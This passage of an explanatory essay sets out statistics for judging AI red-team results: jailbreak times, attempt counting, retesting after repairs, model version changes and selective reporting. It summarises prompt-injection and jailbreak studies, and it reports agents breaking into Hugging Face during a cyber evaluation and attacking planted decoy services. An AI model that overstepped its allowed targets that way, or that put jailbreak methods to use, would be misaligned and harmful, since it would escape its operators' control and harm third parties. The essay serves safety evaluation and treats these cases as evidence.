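The shape also affects how a team should divide its hours. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, compares two 50-hour plans, one with 50 red-teamers who each spend one hour on a wide range of attacks and one with five experts who each spend ten hours on a single category. Under the square law, and if nobody shares what they learn, the five experts accumulate ten times as much hazard (5 × 10² = 500, against 50 × 1² = 50). This holds only if the weakness lies in a category the experts are searching. The chapter describes the choice as a trade-off between coverage and depth, and neither plan is better in general.

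For the same reason, a total such as the 1,000 hours behind Fable 5's launch is hard to interpret without knowing how the hours were divided. With the rising hazard used above, a weak system would survive 1,000 separate one-hour sessions about 15% of the time, but would almost never survive 25 campaigns of 40 hours.

### How long a successful search takes

To judge whether a clean campaign was long enough, a reader needs to know how long successful ones take. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests. They needed 10 minutes for one system and over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

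Jailbreak times vary as much between categories and companies as between generations. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from the institute's red team says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The talk also gives times for the latest models from different providers, roughly 30 minutes for some and five hours for others. More recently, the red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

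Suppose a comparable team spends two hours on a new system and finds nothing. If systems like this one take an average of seven hours to break, a two-hour search will find nothing 75% of the time with a constant hazard and 94% of the time with the rising one. Either way, the result is almost no evidence that the new system is better. These percentages are rough, because seven hours is a single measurement, not an established average. Safeguards on some systems have also improved quickly, so a search that looks long enough by last year's times may be too short this year.

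As of that December, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. A team that skilled was almost certain to find one, so the useful result was how long it took.

The average time to a success is harder to estimate when some campaigns end without one. Statisticians call the times of those campaigns censored, because a success would have taken longer than the recorded time by an unknown amount. Suppose three campaigns succeed after 5, 7 and 10 hours and two others stop without a success after 10 and 40. The successful campaigns average 7.3 hours. If the hazard is constant, the correct estimate divides all 72 hours by the three successes, which gives 24 hours per success.

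This calculation is valid only if the censoring is noninformative. If attackers tend to abandon a system when they see that it will be hard to break, the clean campaigns end too early, and the 24-hour figure is still too low.

### What the order of successes can show

The order of successes and failures can show whether a constant p and independent attempts are plausible. Lindsey imagines a statistician who records only the totals while a coin lands heads once, then tails four times, over and over. The totals fit a coin with a 20% chance of heads, but nobody watching would believe that the tosses were independent.

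He argues that the sequence therefore belongs in the likelihood, particularly when the experimenter must watch each result to know when to stop. He grants that the sequence isn't needed to estimate p if the model is right.

A red team might record three successes in 300 attempts. In one model, the probability of success on each attempt, p, is constant at 1%. In another, the attackers learn, and p rises steadily from almost zero to 2%. The expected number of successes is about three in both models.

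- If the successes came at attempts 281, 290 and 299, the data favour learning by a factor of about 7.
- If they came at attempts 50, 150 and 250, the data favour a constant rate by a factor of about 1.8.

Under the learning model, the 301st attempt also has a 2% chance of success, twice the team's average. The 2% matters more than the average for deciding whether to release the system, since later attackers may start from what this team learned.

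When all 300 attempts fail, the order of the outcomes can't show whether the red team was learning. The log is consistent with a constant success rate of 0.1% and with a rate that was about to rise. Evidence about learning has to come from elsewhere, such as partial successes, earlier campaigns or the same team's record against a system known to be weak.

### What counts as one trial

The formulas for clean records all contain n, the number of independent trials. Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign, where each probe depends on the replies to earlier ones, counts as one trial, however many probes the attacker makes. A second trial requires starting the procedure again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

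One trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. A single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 9, which is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of evidence. She calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match it, if the prompts succeed 0.1% of the time against the unsafe system and half as often against the safe one. Two failed campaigns multiply the odds by 81, and three by 729.

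Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her framework in their own favour by counting adaptive probes as independent trials. An evaluator who credited each of the hundred probes with the 3.17 bits of a whole campaign would claim 317 bits.

The success rate of a whole campaign can be measured by running it several times against a positive control. In principle, one could instead count evidence probe by probe, because the chance that every probe fails is the product of each probe's chance of failing given everything before it, but nobody knows those conditional chances.

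A measured success rate applies only to campaigns of the same length. The 40-hour campaign described earlier succeeds against weak systems 95% of the time and against strong ones 26% of the time, so a clean result provides 3.9 bits of evidence that the system is strong. Because the hazard rises over time, stopping after 20 hours lowers the success rates to 53% and 7%, and a clean result then provides less than 1 bit. A developer who measured the 95% rate on a control and used it to interpret a clean 20-hour campaign on the real system would overstate the evidence fourfold.

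OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip. The card gives this as a measure of effort and does not claim that the search found nothing. Suppose a search of this size did find nothing. If it consisted of 700 independent runs of 1,000 hours each, the 95% upper bound on the chance that one run succeeds would be 0.43%. If it was a single search in which each attempt built on earlier ones, the sample size would be 1 and the bound would be 95%. The single search might well be more powerful, but there's no way to know without a control.

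Trials can also be partly dependent. Teams often write prompts in families, with many variations on one template. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 300 prompts in families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and the 300 prompts are worth about 158. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly. A standard model of that kind, the beta-binomial, gives a system with an average success rate of 1% a 12% chance of surviving all 300 prompts, against 4.9% if they were independent. (Putting 158 into the simple formula gives 20%, which overcorrects.)

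An older disclosure, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, shows how easily failure rates per prompt and per response can be confused. Kaur notes that the card reports four failures among 328 prompts, but that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%. The failure rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one bad response, to 1.2%, if all five responses were bad each time. The card omits the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users because they receive responses.

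### Counting a goal as met if any try succeeds

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate usually measures the share of goals met, where a goal is one piece of unwanted behaviour the attacker wants to produce. Some researchers make one try per goal. Others make many and count the goal as met if any of them succeeds. When the chance of success on one try is p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is

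1 − (1 − p)^K

In a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, one scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first in effect had 392 tries per goal and the second had one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the comparison can't establish which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone on Meta's 2023 Llama 2 chat models. They sent the smaller model each of 160 requests 50 times without a jailbreaking method, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same requests had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods, although it used a somewhat different judge. These percentages don't apply to current models, which have much stronger safeguards, but the number of attempts, K, still affects the score.

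The 98% also assumes that every goal is equally hard. If a tenth of the goals have a 10% chance per try and the rest are impossible, the average chance is still 1%, but 392 tries will meet only about 10% of the goals. Stanford AIMS Lab describes work by Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) on a smoother version of this pattern. For any one goal, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, K, but the share of all goals still unmet shrinks much more slowly, as a power of K, because many goals have a chance per try close to zero. With the beta-binomial model from the prompt families, which also averages 1%, 392 tries meet about 29% of the goals and 784 tries meet only 34%.

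A success rate for one try can make a system look much safer than it is against someone who keeps trying. Converting it into the rate for a persistent attacker requires knowing how difficulty varies between goals. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends that researchers report the number of tries allowed and, ideally, estimate the success probability for each goal separately.

The same choice arises when a red team reports no successes. If it tries each of 100 goals 392 times and never succeeds, it has 39,200 failed tries. If it treats them all as independent, with the same success probability p for every goal, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.008%. But if it wants to estimate the share of goals an attacker could meet within 392 tries, it has only 100 observations, and the bound is 3%.

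## Repairing the system and testing it again

All these counts rest on the assumption that the system stayed the same during the test. But when an attack succeeds, the developer usually repairs the fault and the red team tries again. If the retest finds nothing, the developer may cite only that result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this cycle, "reproduce, mitigate and retest", for jailbreaks that people report to the company. A reader of the retest has to decide how much the earlier failure still matters when its cause is supposedly gone.

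### A test for a nuclear reactor's software

Engineers faced the same problem in the 1990s. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a test of the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The details match those that *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives for the Sizewell B power station in England.

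A "demand" occurs when sensor readings require the software to shut the reactor down and keep it safe. The target was failure on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simpler backup system without software. The utility offered to show statistically that the software met this target, separately from the licensing process. Its simulator could produce demands representative of real ones, and everyone accepted that they could tell whether the software had handled each demand correctly.

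The plan was to run 5,000 demands without a failure. In fact 4,603 are enough for 99% confidence.

The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, whatever the statistics, so after a failure the utility would have to remove the fault and test again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and set it the same test. This looks conservative because it gives no credit for demands handled before the failure, but Littlewood and Wright object that it also ignores the failure.

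### Counting the failure after the repair

Their alternative is a Bayesian rule. Let p be the chance that the software fails on a demand, which plays the same part as the chance that an attack succeeds. They start with a uniform prior. After n demands with r failures, the probability density of p is proportional to

p^r (1 − p)^(n − r)

The software passes once there is at least a 99% probability that its chance of failing on a demand is below 0.001. If it never fails, this takes 4,602 demands, one fewer than the frequentist test requires. After a failure, the utility removes the fault and calculates how many more demands the software must handle without failing, counting every demand and failure so far.

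The middle column of the table gives the total number of demands under this rule, and the last column gives the total under a stricter rule that they prefer.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that p is below 0.001 | Total demands for a 99% chance that the next 46 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

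The number of demands remaining is the total required minus the number already run. If the first failure comes at demand 1,000, the repaired software needs 5,635 more failure-free demands, over 1,000 more than the original test required. If the failure comes at demand 4,602, just before the software would have passed, the repaired software needs 2,033 more. If it comes at demand 2,033, the second test is as long as the original test.

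In the paper's worked example, the software first fails at demand 1,200. The paper gives the number of demands remaining as 5,335, but the figures in its table give 6,635 − 1,200 = 5,435. The software fails again 2,500 demands later, at demand 3,700, and then needs 8,402 − 3,700 = 4,702 more.

Repeating the original test is too lenient after an early failure. If the software fails on its first demand and then handles the next 4,602 correctly, it has one failure in 4,603 demands. The same Bayesian calculation then gives a 94.4% probability that p is below 0.001, short of the required 99%. If the failure instead comes at demand 4,602, passing the repeated test gives 99.9%, more than required.

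Repeating the test has a worse flaw if the repairs don't work. Littlewood and Wright point out that any system will eventually pass, even if nobody ever fixes the faults, as long as the utility keeps putting it through the same test. Software that fails on one demand in 500 has about a 0.01% chance of passing each time, so it will get through after enough tries. Under their rule, every failure adds to the record, and the chance that this software ever passes is only about 0.012%, however long the testing continues. (Software at exactly one in 1,000 would still be certain to pass in the end, as when a team keeps extending a single test.)

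The same rule works for a red team that needs 298 clean attempts, or 472 with one success, to be 95% sure that p is below 1%. If an attack succeeds on attempt 50, the repaired system needs 422 more clean attempts. A report that cites only 298 clean attempts after the repair would not meet this standard.

These calculations assume that demands arrive in random order. The utility found it easier to run them in batches, one for each type of accident. With batches, it can't stop at the first failure, because an early failure may only mean that a difficult batch came first. It has to finish all 4,602 demands, then run 2,033 more if there was one failure, and another 1,767 if there is a second. A red team that attacks one category of harm at a time faces the same restriction.

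### Predicting the next failure

Littlewood and Wright think that a regulator should care less about a bound on p than about how the system will perform. Being 99% sure that p is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it is anywhere between 0.001 and 1. People may be tempted to treat p as 0.001, which they call "a dangerously misleading view".

Under their preferred rule, the regulator chooses a number of future demands and asks for a high probability that the system will handle all of them. With a uniform prior, n clean demands give the next m demands a probability of being clean of

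(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 4,602 clean demands, the chance that the next 46 are clean is 4,603/4,649, or 99%, so the two rules start out equally strict.

After a failure, the stricter rule always requires a longer test than the one before. Even if the first failure comes at demand 4,602, the software needs another 4,627 demands without a failure, because the chance of a failure soon depends on the average of the distribution for p, which is (r + 1)/(n + 2). The first failure doubles the numerator, so the total number of demands has to double. Software that passes the first rule with one failure in 6,635 demands still has about a 1.4% chance of failing in the next 46.

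For a red team, this rule suits a developer who knows roughly how many attacks a system will face.

### What the repair may have changed

Both rules assume that the repair leaves p unchanged, even though removing a fault ought to reduce it. Littlewood and Wright argue that this is the only safely conservative assumption, because nobody knows how much of p came from the fault.

Faults vary enormously in how often they cause failures. Littlewood cites a 1984 analysis of large IBM systems by E. N. Adams, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Faults in the most active class would do so about every 19 months. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them helps less. In one command and control system, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054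 seconds as debugging continued, a 3.6-fold improvement that took almost 12 times as much total testing.

A red team can sometimes estimate the size of a weakness before the developer repairs it, by continuing to attack and checking whether later successes use the same weakness. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time on each of two systems. In the first, a single weakness accounts for 0.9 percentage points of that rate, and in the second, ten weaknesses account for 0.1 points each. Removing the weakness behind the first success would probably cut the rate to 0.1% in the first system, but only to 0.9% in the second. Without a repair, the chance that the first two successes use the same weakness is about 81% for the first system and 10% for the second, so a team that stops for a repair after one success loses evidence about the size of the weakness.

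A repair can also introduce a new fault, which Littlewood considers the most serious objection to predicting the reliability of safety-critical software from its history of repairs. There is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and the record from before the repair contains no information about that harm. He concludes that the conservative approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the time it has run without failure since the last repair.

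His paper with Wright had criticised this approach, but the two papers address different errors. Counting the old failures protects against a repair that achieved little, while starting again protects against one that did damage. A cautious regulator could require whichever test is longer. After an early failure, that would be the length given by Littlewood and Wright's first rule, and after a late one, the original 4,602. Their stricter rule always requires more than the original test, so it covers both cases.

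### Models retrained on successful attacks

The reactor software would have faced new demands after each repair. AI developers often repair a model by training it on the attacks that succeeded, and the easiest retest is to repeat those attacks. A model that has only learned to recognise the old attacks would pass this retest almost as often as one whose underlying weakness is gone. If the first passes 95% of the time and the second 99%, a pass favours the better repair by a factor of only 1.04.

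*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) shows how much results can differ before and after a repair. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the model retrieves for a user, such as an email, to make it leak private information. The researchers generated many successful attacks and trained Gemini 2.5 on them. They then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, with tools that had not appeared in the training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

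They also ran the automated attack methods again, this time optimising against Gemini 2.5. In an email scenario, the best method succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% for Gemini 2.0. In a calendar scenario, it still succeeded 94.6% of the time, down from 100%. The researchers say that without this second test they would have concluded that the model was more robust than it was.

The training lowered the average success rate across three attack methods and two scenarios from about 89% to 42%. (The paper calls this a reduction of about 47%, meaning percentage points.) One method's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. But the researchers used the same attack methods to produce the training examples and to test the result, and they describe any protection against unknown attacks as "unquantifiable".

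Two recent papers on other defences find a similar gap. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) studies AI agents that operate websites, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences for language models. In both, the researchers adapted the attacks to each defence and measured the success rate again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) did the same for Progent, a defence that works outside the model, but found no increase in the success rate.

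| Defence | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Web agent shown examples of refusing | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Web agent with a check on each action | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| The same check on a second type of agent | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Several defences on one small model (average of each one's worst case) | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The rows come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Progent's low rate could mean that the repair held, but the researchers warn that they used a single weak attack on one weak model, and that the rate may reflect the attack as much as the defence.

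Attacks adapted to a defence are sometimes weaker than the old ones. When the Gemini researchers tried three attack methods against eight added defences on Gemini 2.0, the older attacks did better in 8 of the 24 combinations. They suspect that some defences give poor feedback to the search for new attacks without making the model safe. A retest should therefore include the old attacks as well as new ones.

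TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, one type of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on attacks found by its automated attacker. For its next flagship, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of attacks, half of them from an attacker whose output the company had kept out of training, and attackers that adapt over several turns and differ from those used in training. Testing against unfamiliar attackers is a better check on whether the repair generalises than replaying the training attacks, although OpenAI chose both the training and the test attackers.

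An older model will look weak on attacks chosen because they beat it, even if a newer model has just as many weaknesses elsewhere. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warns that the fixed set of attacks in its system card was designed to get past earlier models, so those models' lower scores are expected. A test by the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks collected by April 2026, before either model was released. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

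The same card describes a retest that OpenAI built after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. The test used similarly difficult problems and added decoy targets that a well-behaved model should leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says that it did not build training environments to target this test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. It also cautions that the test covers only two planted services and that the lack of observed attacks does not mean Astra would respect every boundary.

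### When earlier repairs have failed

How well a developer's earlier repairs worked is evidence about whether its latest one did. Penligent, a security vendor, says that, according to the GPT-5.6 system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing and expected to find similar ones after OpenAI had dealt with those it reported.

Suppose a team breaks a system after each of four successive repairs, then fails to break it after the fifth. Assume a campaign finds a weakness 80% of the time if there is one. A reader who sees only the last campaign, and starts with even odds that the system is breakable, ends with a 17% probability that it still is. A reader who knows about the earlier rounds, and starts with a uniform prior on how often this developer's repairs fail, gives the fifth repair a 5/6 probability of failing. After the last campaign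 finds nothing, that reader still gives a 50% probability that the system is breakable.

Littlewood says one could in principle estimate the share of bad repairs this way, though not easily. He notes that a good record would not establish that a particular repair was safe. For that, he sees no good substitute for running the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

### Testing successive versions

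A new model version is a much larger change than the repair of one fault. Even for conventional software, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* says that operating hours count towards a reliability claim only if the software stays exactly the same, with "no updated versions". AI models can also change without a new name. OpenAI takes its comparison figures for older models from recent snapshots, which may score differently from the versions it tested at launch.

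*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreaking methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models. Smaller models also sometimes had lower rates because they could not follow complicated instructions, so a lower rate does not always mean better safeguards. The decline in newer models may partly reflect developers learning to block these published methods.

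Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested this more directly on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Mitra used an automated search to develop new attacks against each generation, then replayed them on the others.

| Generation | Success rate of attacks developed against it | Success rate of attacks developed against other generations |
|---|---|---|
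| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | within 1.4–7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% |

A developer who replayed the Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen the success rate fall from 19.0% to less than 7%, but in the new search Gemma 3 was the weaker model in every run. Mitra made only three runs for each model and does not claim statistical significance. The judge was also unreliable, since a larger model agreed with only 74% of its harmful verdicts in a small audit. Still, the difference in success rate between old and new attacks is large for every generation.

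*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that Fable 5.1 lost most of the gain. The models also differed in the categories where they were weak. The study advises operators not to carry a safety assessment over from one release to the next, even for a minor upgrade.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios. It measured how often agents broke constraints while pursuing a goal, which is not quite the same as how well they resist an attacker. The rate fell in five pairs and rose in four. The two largest increases, of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were too large to attribute to sampling error.

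Test results from an old version are still evidence about the new one, but that evidence weakens as the chance that the update changed the system grows. Suppose 1,000 attack attempts on the old version all failed. A reader who started at even odds between a weak system, where 1% of attempts succeed, and a strong one, where 0.1% do, would now have odds of more than 8,000 to 1 that the old version was strong. If there is a 20% chance that an update turns a strong system into a weak one, the odds that the new version is strong are only about 4 to 1, and more failed attempts on the old version would not raise them above that.

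From there, 173 clean attempts on the new version would make the reader 95% sure that it is strong. A reader who ignored the old version and started again at even odds would need 326.

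## How much a selected report shows

A reader can weigh an earlier failure against a clean retest only if the developer publishes both. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the reader has the full log. In practice, the reader sees only the results that pass the developer's reporting rule, stated or not, which is separate from the stopping rule that determines which attempts take place.

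Stopping rules and selective reporting are easy to confuse because a developer can use both at once. Suppose a developer commissions campaigns of 300 attempts on the same unrepaired system until one of them is clean. The first three campaigns each find a working attack and the fourth finds none. If the developer publishes all four outcomes, the reader can ignore the stopping rule. A campaign finds at least one attack 95.1% of the time if the system is weak (each attempt has a 1% chance of success) and 25.9% of the time if it is strong (a 0.1% chance). Each campaign that finds an attack therefore multiplies the odds that the system is strong by 0.27, and the clean one multiplies them by 15. Together the four outcomes favour the weak system by a factor of about 3.3.

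If the developer publishes only the fourth campaign, a reader who takes it for the whole record will think the evidence favours the strong system by a factor of 15. The stopping rule is the same in both cases, so the error comes entirely from the three missing results.

### The probability of receiving the report

The likelihood principle concerns the probability of the observed data, and this reader has observed a report, so the principle doesn't justify ignoring the missing campaigns. Not Stats Chat (2014) describes two hypothetical scientists, Alice, who collects and analyses data, and Bob, who can't afford to collect any and judges the evidence from the statistics in her papers. Alice can work out the likelihood from her data, but Bob needs the probability that Alice would report those statistics, which depends on how she chooses what to report.

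To find that probability, the reader adds up all the complete records that could have led to the report:

P(report) = sum of [P(complete record) × P(report, given that record)]

The last factor is the reporting rule. It might not contain p, just as a noninformative stopping rule doesn't. But it can take a different value for each record in the sum, so it doesn't cancel unless the reader has the complete record, in which case the sum has only one term.

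Suppose a developer runs two campaigns and publishes a clean one if there is one. The report is the same whether both campaigns were clean, only the first was, or only the second was. For the weak system, the probability of this report is 0.049² + 2 × 0.049 × 0.951, or 0.096. For the strong system, it is 0.933. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9.7, but a reader who didn't know about the other campaign would calculate 15.

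Frequentists treat the choice of what to publish as part of the procedure whose error rate they calculate. Berger and Wolpert mention the common objection that the likelihood principle seems to assume exact knowledge of the statistical model. For a selected report, the model includes the reporting rule, which is usually the part the reader knows least about.

### One clean campaign out of twenty

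If the developer runs 20 independent campaigns of 300 attempts each on a weak system, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.951^20, or 63%. The table assumes that the developer publishes one clean campaign if there are any.

| Campaigns run | Chance of a clean one if strong | Chance of a clean one if weak | Likelihood ratio for strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1% | 4.9% | 15 |
| 2 | 93.3% | 9.6% | 9.7 |
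| 5 | 99.9% | 22.2% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 39.5% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 100.0% | 91.9% | 1.1 |

With 20 campaigns, a reader who began at even odds ends with a 61% probability that the system is strong, instead of 94%. The frequentist p-value for the claim that p is 1% rises from 0.049 to 0.63. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (Colling and Szűcs, 2018) gives the equivalent figure for experiments, where ten independent tests of effects that don't exist have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. It also quotes Charles Babbage, who complained about selective reporting in 1830, calling it "cooking" and remarking that a researcher with many observations must be very unlucky not to find enough that suit him.

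The number of campaigns isn't enough to interpret the report, because the developer could have chosen among the 20 in other ways.

| What the developer publishes | Probability if strong | Probability if weak | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first campaign, whatever it finds (it is clean) | 0.741 | 0.049 | Strong, by 15 |
| One clean campaign, if there is one | 1.000 | 0.634 | Strong, by 1.6 |
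| Every clean campaign (only one appears) | 1 in 9 billion | 0.377 | Weak, by 3.5 billion |
| "No known unresolved attack", whatever happened | 1 | 1 | Neither |

Publishing a campaign chosen at random would be as harmless as publishing the first one, because a random choice doesn't depend on the results. In the third row, the reader can infer that the other 19 campaigns all found attacks, which would almost never happen with a strong system.

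A developer can make the statement in the last row at any release, whatever its search found, by repairing every attack it learns of or deciding that the attack doesn't count. Even if one weak system in ten had an attack that the developer couldn't repair in time, and the developer then withheld the statement, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.1.

Selection can also happen inside a campaign. Suppose the developer would dismiss a single success as out of scope and report 300 attempts with no valid successes. The developer would then issue the same report after either zero successes or one, so the likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 4.9. If the developer would dismiss up to two successes, the ratio falls to 2.4.

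A reader who knows the number of campaigns can correct for the selection. Publishing the best of N independent campaigns cuts the likelihood ratio by at most a factor of N, because a weak system's chance of at least one clean campaign is at most N times its chance in a single one, and a strong system's chance doesn't fall. If each of the 20 campaigns had made 594 attempts, about twice as many as they did, the probability that a weak system survives at least one of them would be back under 5%. The same correction works for e-values. A reader who sees only the highest of the 20 totals can divide it by 20, because the average of all 20 is at least that large.

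### Choosing among results that everyone can see

Bayesians and frequentists both discount a result when the developer has hidden the others, but they can disagree when the developer publishes everything and highlights the best result. Senn (2008) discusses a paradox that the statistician Philip Dawid described in 1994. A Bayesian's conclusion already takes all the data into account, so it doesn't depend on whether the researcher chose the question before or after seeing the results. Frequentists generally hold that this matters.

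Suppose a red team runs one campaign in each of 20 categories of harm, finds attacks in 19 and publishes every outcome, but the summary features the clean category. A frequentist will point out that one clean category was likely even if all 20 had an attack success rate of 1%. A Bayesian who judges each category separately, starting from even odds, gives the clean one a 94% probability of being strong, regardless of who picked it.

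Judging the categories separately seems wrong, though, if they belong to one model with one set of safeguards. A Bayesian can treat the share of strong categories as unknown, with a uniform prior. After 19 broken categories, the probability that the next is strong is about 6.5%, and a clean campaign in that category raises it to 51%. This Bayesian is nearly as sceptical as the frequentist, but the scepticism comes from the 19 published failures. If the developer had hidden them, the reader would have to rely on the reporting rule.

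### An unknown number of campaigns

Readers seldom know how many campaigns a developer ran. A Bayesian can put a prior on the number. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to one campaign, 30% to five and 20% to 20, and expects the developer to publish a clean one if it has one. The probability of receiving the report is then

- if strong, 0.5 × 0.741 + 0.3 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 1.000 = 0.870
- if weak, 0.5 × 0.049 + 0.3 × 0.222 + 0.2 × 0.634 = 0.218

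The likelihood ratio is about 4. Averaging the three ratios in the earlier table with the same weights would give 9.2, which is too high. A weak system produces a clean report mainly when there were many campaigns, so those cases count for more than their prior weight. The report should also raise the reader's probability that there were 20 campaigns, from 20% to 30% if they start with even odds on the system.

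Even a small suspicion that other campaigns went unreported weakens the evidence considerably. If the reader is 95% sure that there was a single campaign and gives a 5% probability to there having been 20, the likelihood ratio is 9.6. Suspicion also limits how much evidence a longer campaign can provide. If there is a 5% chance that the developer would have produced a clean campaign whatever the system was like, a clean report has at least a 5% probability when the system is weak and at most 100% when it is strong. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 20, even if the published campaign included 100,000 attempts.

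A reader with no idea of the number might give each possible total N a weight proportional to 1/N, a standard choice for a quantity of unknown size. Suppose the developer publishes every clean campaign and no broken ones, and one report has appeared. If each campaign has a chance c of being clean, the probability of exactly one clean campaign in N is N × c × (1 − c)^(N − 1). Multiplying by 1/N and adding over every N gives

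c × [1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + …] = c × 1/c = 1

The answer is the same for every c, so the report favours neither system. A strong system tested once or twice and a weak one tested about 20 times fit the report equally well. That prior is extreme, since no developer has run a million campaigns. Any sensible limit on N restores some of the evidence, but the limit has to come from outside the report.

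### The file drawer

Psychologists worked on selective reporting long before red teams did. Robert Rosenthal named the problem in 1979, in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. On the most extreme view, journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% are in file drawers. Rosenthal couldn't count the hidden studies, so he calculated how many it would take to overturn a published conclusion.

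The usual calculation combines z-scores, which measure how many standard errors each result is from "no effect". The combined z-score is their sum divided by the square root of the number of studies. If ten published studies are each significant at the one-sided 5% level (a z-score above 1.645) and their z-scores average 2.06, their combined z-score is 6.5. If the unpublished studies average zero, about 147 of them would lower the combined z-score to 1.645.

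Even with a tolerance of 147, the ten studies could have come from the extreme case, in which all ten are false positives. Ten false positives at the 5% level imply about 190 filed studies. The filed studies' scores would average about −0.11 rather than zero, because the journals published the highest scores. With that average, 62 filed studies would be enough to overturn the conclusion.

Someone reading a red-team report can ask the same kind of question. For a clean campaign of 300 attempts, the likelihood ratio stays above 3 as long as the developer ran no more than eight campaigns, and the reader can judge whether the developer is likely to have run more.

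Selection models go further and give each possible result its own chance of publication. Suppose developers always publish a clean campaign and publish a broken one with probability w, and the reader knows only about campaigns that reach publication. The probability that a published campaign is clean is then

c / [c + w(1 − c)]

where c is again the chance of a clean campaign. If w = 1, the likelihood ratio is the full 15. It falls to 2.8 if w = 0.1, and to 1 if developers never publish a broken campaign.

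w is hard to determine. Replication Index (2018) notes that selection for significance raises the risk of false positives by an amount that depends on how many tests researchers ran, which outsiders don't know. Duval (2000) adds that studies go missing for many reasons, such as students not submitting nonsignificant thesis results or editors rejecting them. Sometimes, though, an outsider has the complete record.

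### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

Drug companies that want to sell a medicine in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and later report the results using the methods they set out beforehand. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with what medical journals published.

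| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
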